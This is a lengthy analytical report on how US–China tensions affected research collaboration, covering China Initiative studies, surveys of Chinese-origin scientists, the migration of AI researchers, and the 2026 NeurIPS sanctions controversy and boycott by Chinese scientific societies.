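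Students with Chinese names who had taken their earlier degree outside China also became 2.3 points less likely to choose the United States. The team sees this as a sign that hostility put off people of Chinese descent whatever their nationality. But the data do not record nationality, so this group could include a Chinese citizen with a master's degree from Singapore.

The result on citations is weaker than it looks, because a general shift away from foreign papers could also have produced it. The published percentages imply that roughly a fifth of the references in Chinese papers went to American work and only about 4 per cent to British work. If Chinese researchers had cited more Chinese papers and cut all foreign references by 8 per cent, the American share would have fallen about 1.4 points further than the British share, which equals the whole estimated effect. Two checks count against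 this explanation. The gap between the shares was steady before 2016, although Chinese science was already growing quickly, and the result hardly changed when the team allowed for separate trends by field and country.

The team used only papers whose authors all had Chinese addresses, so the fall does not come merely from losing American co-authors who cited their colleagues. Even after a drop of 6.5 per cent, Chinese researchers still cited a great deal of American work. In the diffusion model, *p* might have fallen slightly, but nowhere near zero.

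For scientists with Chinese names in the United States, the loss in published work ranged from 2 per cent, counting all papers, to 6 per cent, counting only papers in American journals and weighting each by how often its journal is cited. The rate at which they stopped publishing altogether rose by 7 per cent. In China, scientists who had relied on American papers did not do clearly worse than those who had relied on British ones.

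### Chinese researchers with American co-authors

In *Scientific Isolation?* (2025), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues did find losses in China. They compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had depended heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012, and had no European ones, with 17,858 who had depended on Europeans and had no American co-authors. They followed both groups from 2013 to 2021 in Scopus, a large database of publications, and adjusted for field, seniority and earlier success.

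After 2018, the researchers with American ties published only slightly fewer papers than the comparison group would predict, but citations to each year's papers fell by 3.9 per researcher (±1.5), or about 6 per cent. They also published about 9 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 5 per cent of journals.

The figure for journals is the more trustworthy of the two, although its margin is wide, from about 2 to 16 per cent. Before the investigations, the two groups' output in top journals had moved in parallel, as the method requires, but their citations had not (a statistical test rejects parallel movement with a p-value of 0.006). Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations. When the team used a measure that adjusts for a paper's field and age, the fall in citations was 4.8 per cent.

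An earlier version of the work, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), put the fall in citations at 13 per cent, about twice the later figure, mostly because it used a different denominator. It found a loss of 5.3 citations a year and compared it with the median researcher's 39. A few very successful researchers pull the average far above the median, to 99 in that version, so the loss was about 5 per cent of the average. The later version divides a loss of 3.9 by an average of 64, which gives about 6 per cent, so the estimate has barely changed when both versions use the average. Both the loss and the average are lower than before, apparently because the team now includes years in which a researcher published nothing.

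The 2025 version also shows how the losses came about. Researchers with American ties became less likely to publish with a new American co-author, by 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 24 percent. They found as many new co-authors as before by turning to other countries, but their co-authors' average standing fell. Ties of more than five years became slightly more common, so the early damage was mostly to new relationships.

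Losing an American co-author reduced researchers' output by more than that person's share of the work. If one of four authors is American and all contribute equally, losing the American should reduce output by a quarter of a paper. The estimated loss of papers in top journals was about four times what this rule predicts, as if the whole paper had disappeared. The loss fell mostly on researchers whose American partners had usually been first or last author, the positions that in many sciences go to the person who did most of the work and the head of the laboratory. Researchers whose American partners had played supporting roles lost almost nothing.

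Aghion and colleagues also estimate that without the restrictions, China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. This estimate is much less certain because they assume that the same multiplier applies to every Chinese researcher, and that the investigations caused the whole fall in American collaboration, including during the pandemic.

Flynn's team found no clear loss in China, while Aghion's team found one, but they studied different people. The scientists in Flynn's study read and cited American work, whereas those in Aghion's had worked with Americans. Both groups could still read American papers. The contrast supports Collins's view that scientists learn things by working together that they do not learn from papers. However, Aghion's data also run two years longer, and an American partner brings money and reputation as well as know-how.

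### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024) studied the American side of these partnerships, using the NIH investigations. They compared American life scientists who had published with Chinese colleagues with those whose foreign co-authors came from other countries, and found that the first group became less productive. According to Aghion and colleagues, the effect per scientist was about as large as the one they found in China. But more researchers were exposed in China, where 146,000 had American co-authors in 2018, compared with 99,000 in the United States who had Chinese co-authors.

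In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), a team from two Chinese universities and Northwestern University, have since examined how American scientists responded. They compared 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all outside China. All of them had led or co-led at least one grant.

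From 2019 to 2023, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5 per cent less federal money a year than expected from the comparison group. The reported significance level implies a range of roughly 7 to 27 per cent for this drop. Their total funding fell by 10.8 per cent, a result that is not quite statistically significant. Some of the scientists may have stopped applying for federal grants, and reviewers may have turned others down, but the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

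Many of them also changed topics. Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution collapsed in 2022, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. To measure such moves, the team recorded how often each paper's references came from each journal. It then compared this list, V, with a list, B, from the same scientist's papers in the preceding five-year period:

distance = 1 − cos(V, B)

The distance is 0 if a paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. After 2018, the distance rose more for scientists with Chinese ties than for others.

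Scientists who stayed with their old topics lost the most funding, while those who switched received about as much federal money as switchers in the comparison group. This doesn't prove that switching protected them, since scientists chose whether to switch, and those with good prospects elsewhere may have been the most willing. In fields the team classes as high-risk, including nanotechnology and digital hardware, switching was associated with even larger losses. The team also found no protective effect for junior scientists or scientists of Asian descent.

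Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors did not change topics significantly more than Asian scientists without them. Li and colleagues suggest that both groups may have switched out of fear of scrutiny, in which case the comparison hides the effect. The tensions may also not have caused either group to switch. The data do not settle which explanation is right, but surveys of what scientists fear can help.

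Matching causes a further problem. Aghion's team criticises an earlier study by Moxin Li and Yang Wang, who also worked on the 2026 paper, for choosing comparison scientists by their output just before the investigations. For example, the affected scientists might publish one paper every year, while the others publish one in only half of all years. If researchers select only scientists who published every year before the investigations, the comparison group will consist of people on a lucky run. Their output then falls when the luck ends, which makes the affected scientists seem to have benefited.

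The 2026 study also matches on earlier funding, publications and citations, and Flynn's team matches on earlier output. Matching would hide part of the loss to scientists with Chinese ties if they normally had more funding than the others, and would exaggerate the loss if they normally had less. Matching also produces the good fit between the groups before 2019, so that fit is not evidence against this bias.

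### How far the results apply to AI

None of these teams measured the effect on AI separately. Flynn's team wanted to, but its sample had too few researchers, so it grouped engineering and computing together. In the United States, scientists with Chinese names in these fields published more than expected from the comparison group, while those in biomedicine and health published about 4 per cent less. This difference would make sense if the NIH inquiries caused much of the harm. The boom in machine learning could also have raised output among scientists with Chinese names, if a larger share of them worked in it.

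Other results for computing are less reassuring. Among researchers in China who relied on American work, output in engineering and computing fell by 5.7 per cent, but the margin of error was about 6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Li and colleagues found that 92 per cent of American scientists with Chinese ties were still publishing at the end of 2021, against 95 per cent of the comparison group. Departures were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Both American results could be true if some computer scientists left research while those who remained published more. Li's data also cover a later period.

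Aghion's team found the largest losses in fields that Americans dominate, where a Chinese researcher has few equally good partners elsewhere. China now publishes about three times as many AI papers as the United States, so a Chinese AI researcher who loses an American co-author should find a replacement more easily than a pharmacologist would. This may not hold for research on the most advanced models, which only a few companies build.

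The usual measures also work poorly for AI. Top journals matter less in a field that publishes mainly at conferences. A professor who moved from image recognition to testing models for dangerous capabilities might cite the same few conferences as before, so Li's method would barely detect the change. The data contain little about engineers who don't publish. Company researchers don't depend on federal grants, so they have less to fear from funding agencies, though export controls or a visa refusal could still end a collaboration.

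AI researchers share much of their work as preprints and code, while a biologist may need samples or an instrument that only the American partner has. The losses that Aghion's team found may therefore be larger than those in ordinary AI research, but closer to those in safety work that depends on unpublished details.

The result on doctoral students applies best to AI, because AI depends on graduate schools as much as other sciences do. Fewer Chinese students in American laboratories will probably mean fewer of the partnerships that AlShebli and her colleagues found among scientists who had moved. But some contact could survive less directly through other countries, since a Chinese student in Toronto or London still joins a research group that works with Americans.

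### The years after 2022

None of these studies shows a recovery after the Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Flynn's data stop in 2019 and Aghion's in 2021, so neither could detect one. Aghion's citation estimates were, if anything, still getting worse when the data ended. Li's data run to 2023 and the paper reports no rebound, but grants last several years, and a scientist who applied again in 2022 might not have received the money until 2023 or later.

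Aghion's data do allow a rough estimate of δ, the rate at which contact decays in the diffusion model. American co-authors accounted for 3.5 per cent of Chinese researchers' publications in 2017 and 2.4 per cent in 2021, while the European share stayed at 2.4 per cent. If the fall was steady,

δ = ln(3.5/2.4)/4 ≈ 0.09

At this rate, contact halves in a little over seven years. In top journals the American share fell from 12 to 7 per cent, a rate that halves it in about five years. Both times are longer than the roughly three years the model's main example required, so by these figures the ties were shrinking slowly enough in 2021 for a practice to spread. But the figures cover all the sciences and stop before the later restrictions.

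## Surveys of scientists and records of their careers

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) measured how much scientists of Chinese origin in the United States feared investigation. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 academics at American universities answered an online questionnaire for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to the case against Gang Chen. About a third worked in engineering or computer science.

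| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt unwelcome in the United States as a researcher | 35% |
| Did not feel safe as a researcher, or was unsure | 72% |
| Was afraid of doing research in the United States | 42% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Had considered avoiding federal grants (past and current grant holders only) | 45% |
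| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |

The 72 per cent combines 51 per cent who felt unsafe with 21 per cent who were unsure. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (Yirka, 2023), a news report on the version published in the journal PNAS, describes all 72 per cent as feeling unsafe.

In the previous two years, 42 per cent of respondents had received a disclosure inquiry from their university. At least 30 per cent of the sample therefore felt unsafe or unsure without having received one. Among those who did not feel safe, 67 per cent cited government investigations as a reason and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

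After adjustment for seniority and other characteristics, engineers and computer scientists had about twice the odds of being afraid to do research as mathematicians and physical scientists, but they were no more likely to consider leaving the country. Of the respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Among those who answered a question about their university's attitude, 80 per cent thought it had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and only 3 per cent thought it still did.

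### Who answers, and when

Xie and colleagues had no national list of Chinese-origin academics to draw a random sample from. The Forum asked its members and 11 professional associations to pass on the questionnaire, so the response rate is unknown. People who feel threatened have more reason to answer. If they were twice as likely as others to answer, the 51 per cent of respondents who felt unsafe would correspond to 34 per cent of the whole group. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose and may have shaped their answers to suit it. The team acknowledges that both biases would exaggerate the harm.

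The team takes some reassurance from two similar surveys in 2021. Researchers at the University of Michigan invited 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities. Of the 32 per cent who replied, 59 per cent did not feel safe. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 19 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply felt unsafe, to 87 per cent, if all of them did. In Lee and Li's survey, about half of the Chinese scientists feared government surveillance, but only 6.8 per cent of all the scientists invited had replied. People with the same worries could have volunteered for all three surveys, so the surveys' agreement does not rule out a shared bias. The results differ on leaving. In the Michigan survey, 32 per cent had thought about moving to Asia, compared with nearly half in Xie's.

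The survey also ran during an unusually tense period, in which the case against Chen collapsed and the China Initiative ended. The pandemic may have influenced answers to the question about recruiting students, which compared 2022 with about 2017. But Flynn's team found that doctoral entry by students with Chinese names had fallen by about 15 per cent before the pandemic began.

The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) in Washington reports that, in a newer survey, Chinese students in science and engineering were roughly evenly split between staying in the United States and returning to China. ICAS contrasts this with a stay rate of 87 per cent a decade earlier. That older figure covers people who had earned doctorates. Students on shorter courses may always have been more likely to go home, so the real change is probably smaller than it looks.

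Many scientists in the United States, not only Chinese ones, have thought about leaving. In a poll by the journal *Nature* in March 2025, about 75 per cent of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States were considering it, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. These surveys all covered only people in the United States, so they omit those who had already left and do not show whether scientists in China still want American partners.

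### Who left and who stayed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, worked or studied at American institutions in 2019, and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to institutions in other countries.

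With a sample this small, the 95 per cent range for the share who stayed is 79 to 92 per cent. Even 79 per cent is far higher than one would expect if most people who thought about leaving did so. But the two groups differed, because Xie's respondents were academics in all fields, while 41 of the 87 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who stayed now work for American companies.

If the departures were evenly spread, about 2.3 per cent of the group left each year. At that rate, half would still be in the United States after 30 years. By comparison, the American share of Chinese researchers' publications was halving in about seven years.

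Scientists seem to have acted more consistently on their intentions to avoid grant applications than on their intentions to emigrate, which is harder to do. Federal funding fell for American scientists with Chinese co-authors, which is consistent with this pattern, although rejected applications may explain some of the drop.

For science as a whole, Xie and colleagues estimated return migration from the addresses on papers. They counted people with Chinese surnames whose first paper came from an American institution and who later published from China without an American affiliation.

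| | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | Yearly growth, 2010–18 | Yearly growth, 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
| All fields | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 14% | 12% |

The team concludes that returns accelerated after 2018. The yearly increase in the number of returnees grew, but the percentage growth across all fields was slightly slower than before. In engineering and computer science it was faster than before, but the difference was small enough that chance could explain it. The method also doesn't count a professor who has moved to Beijing as a returnee until their papers stop listing any American affiliation. Pressure on scientists to give up dual appointments could therefore have raised the count without anyone moving.

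In a brief on the same research, Stanford SCCEI, a university centre that studies China's economy, reports that departures to all countries rose by 75 per cent after 2018. The share of departing scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021. The China Initiative cannot account for the whole 75 per cent increase, because departures were already rising before it began, from about 900 in 2010 to 1,400 in 2015, according to ICAS's table.

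It is also hard to tell whether scientists left out of fear or for better opportunities. Xie and colleagues present Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing, as an example of an exodus caused by the China Initiative. According to The Business Times, Zhu told a friend that he returned because China gave him resources he could never have obtained in the United States.

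More recent data suggest that returning has become more common in AI. An Economist analysis of NeurIPS authors, cited by The Business Times, found that 12 per cent of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees were back in China in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because The Economist compared different people in the two years and included degrees from any foreign country. Recent graduates may be returning more often than researchers who were already established in 2019. Part of the rise could also come from researchers leaving the count because they stayed in the United States but joined companies that publish little.

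### Where the newest researchers trained

Return migration has become less important as more researchers stay in China from the start. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang for the Carnegie Endowment, found that more of the NeurIPS 2025 authors it examined worked in China than in the United States. China's share has risen from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent since 2022, while the American share has fallen from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

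Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that the share of authors with a first degree from China who work there rose from 57 to 69 per cent. Ma and Yang could trace only 10,280 of the 25,677 authors because they relied on detailed public profiles. If Chinese researchers at home are less likely to keep such profiles, the true share who stay is higher.

The number of China-educated authors working abroad grew from about 630 in the 2022 sample to about 1,830 in the 2025 sample. Much of that increase reflects the growth of the conference and of the sample, but their share of AI researchers in the United States also rose by four percentage points, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The group that connects the two countries is therefore getting larger, but China's research community is growing faster. For every 100 China-educated authors working in China, about 75 worked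 abroad in 2022 and about 45 in 2025.

At this pace the ratio halves in about four years, close to the three-year halving time at which contact shrinks too fast in the diffusion model's main example. The comparison is rough because people working abroad are only one source of contact, and the ratio leaves out the foreign experience of people who have returned.

About 97 per cent of the authors working in China took their first degrees there, but this figure includes anyone who then earned a doctorate abroad and returned. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, would count as home-grown on this measure despite his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University.

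Better evidence on whole careers comes from one company, DeepSeek. Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 could be between 41 and 65 per cent, depending on the histories of the other 85. The measured share had fallen slightly from 55.2 per cent a year earlier, so DeepSeek was not becoming more purely home-trained. Foreign experience may also be more common at the company's core, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers were among the 145.

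Eighty of the DeepSeek authors had held an American affiliation, and most are now in China. These figures are weak evidence of how often Chinese researchers leave the United States, because those who stayed were unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper.

Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas* takes its data on doctorates from profiles on OpenReview, a website where many AI conferences run their peer review. It lists 596 people with Chinese doctorates in the 2025 cohort alone. Of everyone in its data with a Chinese doctorate, 79 per cent are now in China. The other fifth suggests that even researchers who take their doctorates in China sometimes form foreign ties later. The Atlas is still an early version, so its figures are provisional.

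### A link that joint papers miss

Suppose a Chinese-born engineer at Google tells a former classmate at Alibaba why a published safety test gives misleading scores. The conversation could help Alibaba run the test, but it would not show up in a count of joint papers. The 41 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who work for American companies could share knowledge this way, as far as their employers' secrecy rules allow, but nobody has measured how often such conversations happen.

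A researcher trained wholly in China can read the same papers, but has no former supervisor or classmates in an American laboratory who could explain what the papers leave out. Foreigners who moved to China could fill some of the gap. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). So far, only about 3 per cent of the NeurIPS authors working in China took their first degrees elsewhere.

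Researchers who return to China can spread practices faster than those who stay in California, because they bring tacit knowledge with them and can pass it on to students who never leave. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went back, five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups and two took senior roles at large technology companies. Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in 2025. People in such positions could introduce the testing methods they knew abroad if their new employers wanted those methods. But what returnees know goes out of date, and senior staff at Chinese AI companies may now need official approval to travel.

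Companies with staff in several countries are another link that is also under strain. After the Chinese authorities intervened in the Manus sale, the backer of MiroMind, another AI start-up, separated its Chinese and global operations and banned them from sharing code with each other, according to The Business Times.

We can learn little about new entrants from the fact that the older group stayed. Its members had already obtained visas and places at American institutions by 2019, and the sample leaves out everyone who applied unsuccessfully or never applied. Some members of the group who were students in 2019 may also still leave, because the *China AI Atlas* puts the usual delay before researchers return at seven to ten years.

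Newcomers face different conditions. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon's (2026) brief for the Quincy Institute. AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* (2026) reports that new international enrolment from all countries fell by 17 per cent in autumn 2025. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that international applications for American doctorates starting in 2026–27 fell by 21 per cent, and that the Department of Homeland Security has proposed a $100,000 fee for foreign graduates who stay on to work under their student visas. These figures don't separate out Chinese AI students, and fewer applications may not mean fewer students if the best departments still fill their places.

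If the older group keeps leaving at 2.3 per cent a year, about 60 of the original 100 will still be in the United States in 2040. By then their former classmates in China will be middle-aged or older, and most of the engineers who run safety tests will have trained after them.

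## Conference access: visas, sanctions and boycotts

Researchers who trained entirely in China and have no former classmates in American laboratories can still meet American colleagues at conferences. They need a visa and an organiser that will accept their papers, and some company staff reportedly also need official approval to travel. In March 2026 NeurIPS seemed for four days to have excluded some of China's largest technology companies, and Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott.

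### Visas and the move to several cities

Nobody seems to publish a count of China-based researchers who missed AI conferences because they were refused a visa or received one too late. Organisers probably have partial data. According to NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025*, for example, people could cancel their registration after a refusal. But a count of cancellations would omit anyone who expected a refusal and never registered.

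Most of the individual cases on record involve other nationalities or other fields. In 2018 and 2019 Canada refused visas to many African researchers who planned to attend the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS. Zimmer's *As Visa Difficulties Persist, Scientists Push for Change* describes a Russian student who could not present her poster at a cognitive science conference in Montreal. Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance* reports that Chinese scientists have had trouble entering India and that some American government scientists have missed meetings because they could not use federal money for travel.

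President Trump's proclamation of May 2020 covers student and exchange visas, so it does not directly keep Chinese researchers away from American conferences, which foreign visitors normally attend on business visas. However, officials may hold a visa application for extra security checks, and the delay can make a researcher miss the conference. NeurIPS notified authors of its decisions on 24 September 2026, according to its *2026 Conference* page, and the main meeting opens on 6 December. An author who waited for the decision before applying had just over ten weeks to get a visa and possibly Chinese travel approval.

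NeurIPS held its 2025 conference in Mexico City as well as San Diego, citing visa difficulties and rapid growth. Authors who could not travel to San Diego had priority in Mexico City, but the organisers did not say which countries they came from. The Mexico City site had room for about 500 people and NeurIPS planned about 240 posters there, while the whole conference drew roughly 25,000 people, according to KrASIA. IJCAI, another large AI conference, added a meeting in Guangzhou to its main one in Montreal that year, so authors in China could present their work without a visa.

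In 2026 NeurIPS will meet in three cities for the first time. The main conference is in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December, as NeurIPS (2026) announced in its October newsletter. Chinese citizens need visas for all three countries, but someone refused a visa by one may still be able to attend in another.

Spreading a conference over several cities helps people attend, but it also separates them. NeurIPS accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta, and each city has its own invited speakers. Suppose that 70 per cent of Chinese participants go to Sydney, 20 per cent to Paris and 10 per cent to Atlanta, while 20 per cent of Americans go to Sydney, 10 per cent to Paris and 70 per cent to Atlanta. The chance that a given Chinese participant and a given American are in the same city is then

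(0.7 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.23

With these invented percentages, a single American site would bring more Chinese and American researchers together as long as at least a quarter of the Chinese participants could get visas. Extra sites help authors present their papers but may do little for the informal contact through which researchers share tacit knowledge.

### Four days in March 2026

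NeurIPS released its handbook for authors on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis, reproduces the original clause on sanctions. In the clause, NeurIPS said it would not accept papers from "sanctioned institutions" because US law prohibited it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represented them. The clause linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

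On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society for Chinese computer scientists, called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. The Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily reports that the CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule promptly. Chinese universities often use that list to judge researchers' work, so removing NeurIPS could have made a paper there less valuable to its authors for years.

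Two more societies joined in on 26 March. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott and announced plans to drop NeurIPS from its own list, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also objected, according to Global Times. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for Chinese scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (quoted in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

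Some researchers, in China and elsewhere, withdrew individually. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although she had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country (The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*). An AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) mentions two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles and a University of Illinois professor who declined to review. The summary is weak evidence because it gets other facts wrong, but The Wire China also found that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. There is no public total of refusals or resignations.

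On 27 March 2026, CAST announced that it would stop accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 (CAST, *Statement*, 2026; Yicai Global, 2026). It would instead spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It would also stop recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in applications for CAST projects.

The second measure applies only to CAST's own projects, a narrower scope than much of the coverage suggests. CAST still recognises the influence of a NeurIPS paper if a Chinese national society has evaluated it fairly. Universities and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a far larger funder of research, remained free to count the papers. But a young researcher might take CAST's decision as a warning that a NeurIPS paper could cause trouble later.

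NeurIPS apologised later that Friday and, in a statement on its website, blamed a miscommunication with its legal team. The handbook had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. The organisers changed the link and rewrote the rule.

### Whom the rule excluded

News reports differ on which organisations NeurIPS had barred. Global Times and Tang said the ban covered those on the SDN list, which they said included about 873 Chinese entities. Reuters named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those excluded. The Wire China described a database with dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

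The original clause in the NeurIPS handbook did not define "sanctioned institutions", and the tool it linked to searches several Treasury lists. One is the SDN list, and another covers companies that the Treasury connects with China's military or surveillance industries but only bars Americans from trading in their securities. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that Huawei and SMIC are on this second list. A reasonable author would have understood the original rule to cover both lists, and NeurIPS conceded in its apology that the rule had gone too far.

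Global Times quotes the revised wording as if it were the original, which makes the first version look narrower than it was. Caixin's summary puts Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list. If they were on it, NeurIPS would still be barring them. Yicai Global refers to the "entity list", which the Commerce Department maintains and the Treasury's tool does not include.

| Author's institution | Rule of 23 March | Revised rule |
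|---|---|---|
| On the SDN list | Barred | Barred |
| On the Treasury's investment list, such as Huawei | Barred, on a natural reading | Accepted |
| Only on the Commerce Department's Entity List, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Unclear | Accepted |

The figures of 873 and "dozens" probably count different things. If 873 is correct, it covers organisations that NeurIPS barred both before and after the correction. Few of them are likely to write machine learning papers, because the list targets groups such as drug traffickers and terrorists, according to The Wire China. The mistake added companies on the Treasury's other lists, and "dozens" is a plausible number for those.

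Baptista, reporting for Reuters, describes the March rule as an expansion of an earlier, narrower ban. This fits NeurIPS's claim that the revised rule matches its past practice. The revision still leaves some authors unsure whether they are eligible, because NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page excludes anyone the organisers reasonably believe to be "affiliated with" an SDN but does not define affiliation. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.

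NeurIPS withdrew the broader rule well before papers were due in May, so no papers were rejected under it. Any lasting harm would come from researchers losing confidence in the organisers.

### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

An American organiser had once before excluded Chinese researchers and then reversed its decision. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE, a large engineering society that publishes journals and runs conferences, then stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, although they could still submit their own. The CCF protested that time too. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the department clarified that export rules did not forbid peer review.

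The legal question was easier in 2019 because it concerned export rules, which exempt fundamental research. Under sanctions law, peer review might be a prohibited service, and no court has decided the question, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that journals needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so the IEEE could continue editing work from Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter. That decision concerned countries, not people on the SDN list. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC also accepted that, under narrow conditions, letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference is not a prohibited service.

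The unsigned analysis argues that the 2026 correction is more fragile than the 2019 one because NeurIPS changed its own reading of the rules without a public clarification from the Treasury, whereas in 2019 the government told the IEEE what the rules meant. Stricter enforcement could therefore lead NeurIPS to change its reading again. The concern is reasonable, but the reaction in March gave other organisers a strong reason to check their rules before publishing them.

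Some researchers want conferences to leave the United States. Foreign venues make visas easier for some authors but do not solve the sanctions problem. NeurIPS adopted its sanctions rule for a conference in Sydney, where American law still applies to it because the foundation that runs it is American. An independent organiser would have more freedom. European researchers set up a separate offshoot of NeurIPS in 2025, according to *Scientists skip key US meetings*, from the news digest Briefly.

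The speed of the reversal partly reflects how much organisers depend on researchers in China. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had become the largest contributor of papers to NeurIPS. Chinese researchers also do a lot of the reviewing, though NeurIPS publishes no figures by country. If their submissions and reviews fell in equal proportion, the workload for everyone else would hardly change. The boycott therefore threatened the conference's standing more than its ability to review papers. The boycott probably hastened the apology, but NeurIPS had also discovered a legal mistake, and researchers outside China were complaining.

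In 2019 and again in 2026, a non-profit organisation interpreted a sanctions or export list cautiously and cut off researchers it was legally allowed to work with. Neither government had ordered a break in scientific ties. Chinese societies then widened the 2026 dispute by asking all their members to stay away, though the rule had never affected the great majority of them.

### Whether the boycott held

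CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. In April, a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit, partly because his co-authors in different places and companies had different priorities. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior role overseeing reviewers, told the magazine that many of his peers would not submit because they feared that others in China would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that it would hurt their careers. Both men spoke anonymously, and journalists tend to seek out people with strong views, so the interviews show that the boycott influenced some researchers but not how many.

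There is also evidence that Chinese participation continued. Months after the dispute, the organising committee listed on NeurIPS's website still included people at Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than in 2025, but it did not break them down by country. The CCF had threatened to delist the conference if NeurIPS did not correct the rule. It does not seem to have announced a delisting or an end to the boycott.

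NeurIPS has apparently not published submissions or acceptances by country for 2026, and attendance will not be known until the conference opens on 6 December. Even a count of accepted papers could be misleading, because China's share was already rising. Let s be the share of papers that would have come from China without a boycott, and b the fraction of those papers that the boycott removes. The observed share is then

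s(1 − b) / (1 − sb)

If the Chinese share of NeurIPS papers would have grown from 40 to 43 per cent without the boycott, and the boycott removed a tenth of the Chinese papers, the observed share would be 40.4 per cent, almost unchanged. A better test would compare NeurIPS with a similar conference that nobody boycotted. At ICLR in April 2026, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40 per cent of author affiliations on poster papers, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). Authors had submitted those papers before the dispute, so the figure provides a baseline but no evidence about the boycott's effect.

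Joint US–China papers may be more sensitive to a boycott than the overall Chinese share, because a single unwilling author can keep a paper out of NeurIPS. Even a modest boycott could therefore noticeably reduce WIRED's yearly count of joint papers. That count could fall without any collaboration ending, since researchers could send the same work to another conference or post it as a preprint.

### Chinese alternatives

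CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences within weeks of the dispute to discuss making the events more competitive, according to the former area chair. CAST had also promised those conferences some of the money it withdrew from NeurIPS. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu that researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

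A strong Chinese conference would take years to build. Researchers submit to NeurIPS because employers everywhere value it, and employers value it because the best researchers submit. Money can pay for travel and venues but cannot quickly create that reputation. Chinese officials and universities could speed up the process within China by giving papers at domestic conferences the same weight as NeurIPS papers in hiring and promotion. Foreign employers would probably take longer to follow.

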